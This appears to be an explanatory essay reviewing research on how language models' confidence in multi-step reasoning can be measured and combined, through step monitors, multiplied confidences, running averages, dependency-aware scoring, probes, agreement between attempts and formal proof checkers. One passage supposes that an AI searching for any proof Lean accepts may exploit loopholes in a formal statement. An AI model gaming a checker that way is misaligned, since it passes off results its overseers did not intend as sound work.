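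A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common errors are, just as the reliability of a witness's report depends on how common the reported event is. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and a monitor flags 80 percent of wrong steps and 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 80 wrong ones and 90 sound ones, so its precision is 47 percent. A monitor with that precision is good enough for Qwen but harmful to Llama. Halving the false alarms raises the precision to 64 percent.

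False alarms also accumulate along a chain. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of sound steps and the first error comes at step six, it has a 77 percent chance (0.95^5) of reaching the error without a false alarm. Theron counts the other 23 percent as lost accuracy, which is too pessimistic because a false alarm does not usually ruin a solution. A false alarm lowers Llama's accuracy by 13 points, so its expected loss would be about 3 points.

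### Do the results hold for newer models?

Theron ran this study alone, testing 2024 models with at most 14.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on school-level mathematics. Much larger models that companies have trained to reason may monitor themselves better. Theron also asked the models for their confidence only while they were solving a problem. Asking again in a separate conversation, or reading the token probabilities, might have revealed doubt that the written percentages did not show.

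*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) found signs that a model's internal activity carries information about errors that its stated confidence does not. The researchers gave small models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly (discrimination above 0.98). The models' stated confidence was either very high or very low, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones. The same held for a model in reasoning mode. The classifier could detect the inserted errors, but it was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

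The untargeted response to doubt also appears in newer models. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) stopped reasoning models just before they committed to an answer and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then answer by itself or ask a tool for help. Across nine small and medium-sized models and two sets of questions, the doubtful sentence always led to more requests for help than the confident one, by a median of 20.6 points. For two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

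A model that knew its own limits would follow the doubtful sentence on questions it cannot answer and ignore it on the others. As a check, each model also answered the same questions without a tool. In the nine smaller models, a median of 42 percent of the changes in behaviour were in the right direction, only 2 points more than random changes would have achieved. The larger models' strong response therefore makes them easy to steer, and how well they are steered depends on whoever supplies the doubt.

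In these experiments, the doubt came from outside the model. None of them measured a frontier reasoning model's confidence in each step and in the chain as a whole throughout a long solution. That test would show whether Theron's main result still holds.

### How reasoning can make a model too sure

Longer reasoning often makes a model more confident in its answer, as measured by the probability of the answer's tokens, even though it should give the model more chances to detect its own uncertainty. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning on four sets of questions, including visual mathematics and the identification of pet breeds.

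When models answered without reasoning, the token probabilities of an answer were often the best guide to whether it was right. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made the probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one example, a model had to read a length from an image and answered 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only told to.

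Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 23 = 381 and then begins its final answer. The next token is almost certain to be 381, although the correct product is 391. The high probability reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning above it and no longer includes any doubt about the multiplication. The token probability is therefore a step confidence for the last step, and a reader who mistakes it for chain confidence will trust the answer far too much.

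The missing doubt comes back if the reasoning itself can vary. The probability that a model gives a certain answer is a sum over everything it might have written on the way:

P(answer) = sum over all reasoning r of P(r) × P(answer | r)

If a model would write 391 in 60 of 100 attempts, 381 in 30 and something else in 10, each attempt ends with a token probability near 1, but only 60 percent of the attempts give the most common answer. This is why agreement between repeated attempts remained a reliable signal in the vision-language experiments, and often improved with reasoning. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of measuring uncertainty in text models and also found that methods based on agreement did best.

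Agreement among a model's answers can also mislead, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on and off without changing anything else. Each size answered 1,171 problems eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38 to 51 percent in the smaller model. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both settings.

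The two studies are consistent if agreement between attempts still separates easy questions from hard ones but becomes weaker evidence of a correct answer on the hard ones. Reasoning also made the models right more often and cut the share of problems on which most attempts were wrong by a factor of 2.7. On the familiar mathematics problems, voting between attempts corrected about the same fraction of the remaining errors with reasoning as without it.

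Token probability did worse. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study in which written reasoning raised confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Someone who set a confidence threshold for a model before switching on its reasoning could therefore accept the answers that most needed checking.

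## How could a machine be given a signal of accumulating doubt?

The models in Theron's study reported their confidence in the latest step as their confidence in the whole chain, so the total did not reflect doubt about earlier steps. Engineers can try to account for that doubt with an outside program that multiplies together the model's confidence figures for each step, asks a second model to grade each step, reads the first model's internal activity, or runs the first model several times and compares the answers. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check every step, which removes the need for an estimate.

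### Multiplying the stated confidences

The most direct method is to apply the product rule to the confidences a model states. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses it to test a chatbot that answers questions about Vietnamese news. A second model, the judge, compares the chatbot's answer with a reference answer. It writes a few questions about the comparison, answers them in turn and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The program multiplies these confidences and sends the case to a person if the product falls below a threshold.

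In one case the reference answer gave the number, dates and designs of silver coins in a treasure, while the chatbot said only that the treasure included silver coins. The judge's confidences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 multiply to about 0.1, so the case went to a person. The people who labelled this answer also disagreed, so the low product seems to have reflected a real ambiguity.

The test covered 300 questions. With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, GPT-4o-mini's products flagged more than 90 percent of its wrong verdicts, and less than 30 percent of all cases were sent for human review. Gemini 1.5 Pro's products flagged only about 60 percent of its wrong verdicts, and about 45 percent of cases were sent for review. Both judges had an easier task than Theron's models because they assessed finished answers alongside the correct ones.

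A fixed threshold also penalises long reasoning. A three-step chain needs an average confidence of about 0.74 per step to reach 0.4, and a seven-step chain needs about 0.88. When Dang and colleagues allowed more steps, the judges sent more cases to people.

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) multiply probabilities for claims about the result instead of for successive steps. Their method starts with the claim that an AI agent completed its task. A model splits this claim into smaller ones that must all be true for it to hold, and attaches evidence from the record of the agent's run. A model then gives each of the smallest claims a probability, and a program multiplies these probabilities.

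They tested the method on 2,094 runs by three agents, covering software repairs, office work and other long tasks. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate. When the model Qwen-3.8 27B simply stated how likely the agent was to have succeeded, its error was 0.18, 0.49 and 0.41 on the three sets of tasks. When it judged the smaller claims separately and the probabilities were multiplied, the error was 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11. Having the model write out the claims and then give one overall figure helped very little, so most of the gain came from judging the claims separately and combining the results.

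On a separate set of runs, King and colleagues compared several ways to combine the same probabilities:

| Rule | Calibration error, office tasks | Calibration error, software tasks | Discrimination, office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Smallest probability | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

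The third rule is Adams's limit, which assumes the worst arrangement of errors. The product gave the best calibration but was slightly worse than the average at separating successes from failures. Juslin and his colleagues found a similar result in simulations of human judgement.

The product can also be too low. When GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the probabilities, their product averaged 0.15 on office tasks that the agents completed 39 percent of the time, an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. One likely cause is that some of the claims were unnecessary, since every unnecessary claim with a probability below 1 wrongly lowers the product. Three models checked the claims that Qwen-3.8 27B wrote for office tasks and judged only 42 to 64 percent of them necessary.

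A product also stays low after the agent corrects its own error. In one office task, an agent tried to open a support case with a status the system didn't allow, then fixed the mistake and finished the job. Because the evidence included the failed attempt but not the correction, the claim that the agent had followed the rules got 0.10, and the whole run got 0.08. King and colleagues note that a user can trace the low figure to that claim, look at the record and overrule it.

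Better input figures would help any of these rules. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used a five-point scale to compare models' confidence on 200 proofs and found that stronger models tend to be better calibrated.

### Passing a running confidence from step to step

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, avoid asking the model for its confidence. They use the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote. Many tokens, such as "so" and "therefore", say little about whether the reasoning is right, so the method keeps only those with strong links to the previous step. It finds the links from attention, the weights that control how much one token influences another. Averaging over the remaining tokens gives a confidence for the step, called q. The program then updates a running total, p:

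new p = δ × q + (1 − δ) × old p

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the newest step counts. Mao and Venkat tested the method with two models, on Chinese university-entrance mathematics and on questions about cause and effect. It had the lowest calibration error in three of the four comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on the mathematics, its error was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the best competing method. The exception was Gemma3-12B on cause and effect, where its error was 11.0 points, compared with 10.1 for the best competing method. Values of δ between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best.

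This running total is a weighted average, so it does not accumulate doubt. Ten steps at 0.95 leave it at 0.95, and so do a thousand. The effect of a single doubtful step also fades. If δ is 0.4 and every step has a confidence of 0.95 except the second, which has 0.3, the running confidence drops to 0.69 at step two, recovers to 0.89 by step five and is back at 0.95 by step ten. The product at step ten is 0.19. Many people made the same mistake when they judged marbles drawn from several boxes. The method may still have a low calibration error, because its confidence can match how often a model is right on a given test, but it will make a long chain with one bad early step look safe.

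Two other designs avoid this kind of forgetting. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) scores a solution by the average confidence of its least confident tenth, which separates right solutions from wrong ones better than the average over the whole text. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that confidence tends to rise during reasoning even when the answer is wrong, and that early steps separate right from wrong attempts better than later ones. Its method therefore adds up signs of instability and gives the early ones more weight, whereas Mao and Venkat's formula gives the most weight to the latest step.

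### Following what each step depends on

Plain multiplication treats every step as equally necessary, but a written solution often contains side calculations and second arguments for the same point. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scores each claim by how well the earlier claims support it, and allows for the chance that those earlier claims are unsound.

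ARES goes through the solution many times. At each claim, a checking model estimates the probability that the claims kept so far support it. The program then keeps the claim with that probability and otherwise drops it, so that later claims cannot rely on it in that pass. A claim's score is the average of its estimates across all passes. For a ten-step chain, 265 passes are enough to get every score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90 percent confidence.

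Suppose a model must decide whether a bridge is older than the town's railway station, which opened in 1905. It has a blurred photograph of a plaque and a faded map, and it reasons in four steps:

1. The plaque gives the date 1894 (probability 0.8).
2. A map dated 1898 shows the bridge (0.7).
3. The bridge was built before 1900 (0.95 if step 1 or step 2 is sound, and 0 if neither is).
4. The bridge is older than the station (0.98 if step 3 is sound, and 0 if not).

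Plain multiplication gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.52. ARES considers which of the first two claims survive:

| Claims kept | Probability | Support for step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plaque and map | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Plaque only | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Map only | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0 |

The average support for step 3 is 0.94 × 0.95, or 0.893. Step 4 then scores 0.893 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

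Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. The chain confidence, 0.52, is the chance that all four lines are right. The chance that the conclusion has sound support is 0.88, because the conclusion needs only one of the two pieces of evidence. A controller that multiplied the lines' confidences and sent back every solution below 0.6 would reject this one, even though the second piece of evidence makes the argument stronger.

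The 0.88 holds only if the two misreadings are independent. If one scanner fault blurred both images, the model might misread the map every time it misread the plaque. The map would then add no evidence, and the figure would be 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.74. ARES would not account for this dependence unless the solution mentioned the scanner.

To test ARES, You and colleagues removed one rule from artificial puzzles, so that one step failed and later steps inherited the error. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are right. With GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, ARES scored at least 0.89 on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. On ordinary solutions, ARES had almost no advantage. It scored 0.640 on one collection, where a model that graded the whole solution at once scored 0.643.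 According to You and colleagues, this is because ordinary solutions contain few inherited errors and people have not always labelled them.

How well the method works also depends on its checking model. In tests by You and colleagues with the small model Qwen3-4B, which often accepted whatever claim came next, ARES did worse on one collection than a method that checked each claim only against the original facts.

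*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks support more simply. A judge model decides whether each step agrees with the source text, fits the steps before it and helps the conclusion. The program uses these verdicts to adjust a raw confidence taken from the answering model's internal activity. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the adjustment cut calibration error from 0.020 to 0.011 and average squared error from 0.157 to 0.049.

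The second drop is suspiciously large. The same judge decides whether the steps hold up and whether the final answer is correct, so part of the gain may come from consistency between its own verdicts. On three other sets of questions, the squared error fell by much less, and on one of them the calibration error rose slightly.

### Models trained to grade steps

A general-purpose model can judge steps, but researchers also train models, called process reward models, specifically to grade them. The best-known early example comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems as right, wrong or neutral, and a model learned to predict the labels. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities for its steps, then picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions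 to each problem. This gave the right answer to 78 percent of the test problems, compared with 72 percent for a grader trained only on final answers.

Human labels are expensive, so a system called *Math-Shepherd* generated labels automatically. It continued a solution many times from a given step and scored the step by how often the continuations reached the right answer. A grader trained on these scores learns something closer to the probability of reaching the right answer than to the probability that the step is correct. A wrong step scores high if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step scores low if the problem is very hard. Multiplying such scores along a chain would therefore count the same difficulty many times.

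By 2025, researchers knew that graders are poor at judging steps that follow an error. If step three is wrong and step four follows from it correctly, a grader that sees both may accept step four. On one collection of long solutions, You and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.38 when it graded whole solutions at once, compared with 0.71 for ARES using the same model. They also report that ARES improved when it used a trained step grader as its checking model.

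Stronger models have made grading more accurate. Theron's judge, Claude Opus 5.5, located 85 of 100 errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 sound solutions. If one solution in ten were flawed, about 67 to 76 percent of its flags would mark the faulty step, which is above the break-even precision of three of Theron's four models. But Theron gave the judge a reference solution and the final answer, which a monitor doesn't have for a new problem.

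### Reading the model's internal activity

A grader reads what a model wrote. A probe reads the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it writes. It is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, learns from answers that people or other models have marked right or wrong, and gives the probability that a new answer is right. Yu and colleagues compared several probes on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained them on HotpotQA, then tested them on new questions of the same kind and on three other sets. The table gives discrimination, where 0.5 is chance:

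| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (perplexity) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAPLMA, a probe from 2023 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| UHead, a probe from 2025 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ChainUQ | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The probes did much better than token probabilities, so the model's activity carries information about its errors. The newest probe was only slightly better than the oldest, and all usually did worse on unfamiliar questions. MuSiQue, whose questions require longer chains of facts, was the hardest for the probes.

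Each of these probes gives one score for the whole answer, not one for each step. Goel and colleagues' classifier could detect whether an earlier step had been corrupted, but not whether the final answer would be wrong. Probes also need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on models that companies offer only through a website or a paid API.

### Agreement between several attempts

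A program can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among its answers alone. It asks the same question several times and uses the share of attempts that give the most common answer as the confidence. Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the program has to compare their meaning. Of the two best methods in Ou and colleagues' comparison, Deg measures how similar each answer is to the others, and EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. How well each method worked varied across the trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks tested.

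Each attempt works through the whole chain, so doubt at any step can make the answers differ. Nobody has to divide the reasoning into steps or give each one a probability. But if a flaw leads every attempt to the same mistake, the answers will agree, as they often did when Althoubi's models reasoned before answering.

Suppose that on 80 percent of questions each attempt is right with probability 0.9, and wrong answers never match. On the other 20 percent, every attempt makes the same mistake. If five attempts agree, their answer is right with probability 0.70. If ten agree, the probability is only 0.58, because ten attempts are all right less often than five, while a shared mistake always produces agreement. Mathematicians have the same problem when two proofs of a theorem rely on one doubtful result.

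Judging one attempt repeatedly is an even weaker method. King and colleagues had Qwen-3.8 27B decide ten times whether an agent's run had succeeded, and used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence. The calibration error was 0.24 on the software tasks and 0.45 on the other two sets, about as bad as asking once. The model read the same record with the same blind spots all ten times.

Repeating the whole run would give better evidence but cost more. King and colleagues' agents cost between $0.15 and $1.06 per run on average, while scoring a run with their method cost $0.04 to $0.07. An agent that has already sent an email or changed a customer's record also can't simply repeat the run to see whether it gets the same result.

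### Verifying the steps instead of estimating them

A proof checker such as Lean or Coq takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof and shows where.

If the kernel works properly, every step it accepts is right, so the only doubt about the steps is doubt about the kernel. That doubt does not grow with the length of the proof. If someone is 99.99 percent sure that the kernel is sound and 97 percent sure that the formal statement means what it should, they can be about 97 percent sure of the theorem, whether its proof has a hundred steps or a million.

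In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" to infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

The checker confirms only the statement as written, which includes the outside force, so the proof leaves open whether a fluid with no force acting on it can blow up. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) describes how the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge answered that question in November with a heavily AI-assisted proof, which also has a computer-checkable version. Every step of the September proof was right, but a reader who took it to cover fluids with no outside force as well would have been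 wrong.

Someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement that overlooks these conventions can be easy to prove and mean something its author didn't intend. An AI system that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may well find such a loophole. A proof can also rest on an assumption that its author added without proving it, though Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem.

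Reading a page of definitions is much easier than checking thousands of steps, so the remaining doubt is small and easy to locate. But the method works only where people can write the reasoning formally. A checker could confirm that if the pass closes, the truck can't come and the shop will have no bread, but not whether the storm will close the pass.

### Using the signal

The human experiments suggest that the signal need not be precise, since two levels of confidence were enough to explain how people used one judgement in making the next. Models don't seem to need a precise signal either. When Theron inserted a confidence of 50 percent at a wrong step, three of the four models corrected nearly as many errors as they did with 10 percent.

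Even a coarse signal of doubt needs to show where errors are likely. The product method's estimates were close to the true success rate, but its discrimination, or ability to separate successes from failures, was only 0.57 to 0.65 with Qwen-3.8 27B. A manager could use it to estimate roughly what share of an agent's work to trust, but it is much less helpful for choosing which jobs to check.

The signal also has to trigger a check. People who feel that their first answer is right rarely reconsider it, and a program that stops a model once its confidence is high makes the same mistake. In an example from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), a model reached the wrong answer, 998, at the third step with a confidence of 0.91. A rule based only on that step would probably have stopped the model there, but the paper's method lets it continue until its answer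 stays the same over several steps. Other designs send doubtful work elsewhere. Dang and colleagues send it to a person, and *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) uses token probabilities to judge whether a model can handle the next step.

The comparison with people doesn't show what a model should do after a doubtful step, because the people watching the dots couldn't go back and a model usually can. The model should go back if the warning is reliable enough to justify the risk of spoiling sound work.

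A person's confidence about the dots came from the same evidence as the judgement itself, but a grader or a probe is a separate system that makes its own mistakes, so someone has to test it too. People also feel less certain about answers that take them longer, but a language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the step is easy or hard.

A model can try the same problem again with no memory of its first attempt, whereas a person who rereads a proof remembers why each line seemed right the first time. But ten copies of a model share the same training, so they may have more blind spots in common than ten mathematicians from different departments.
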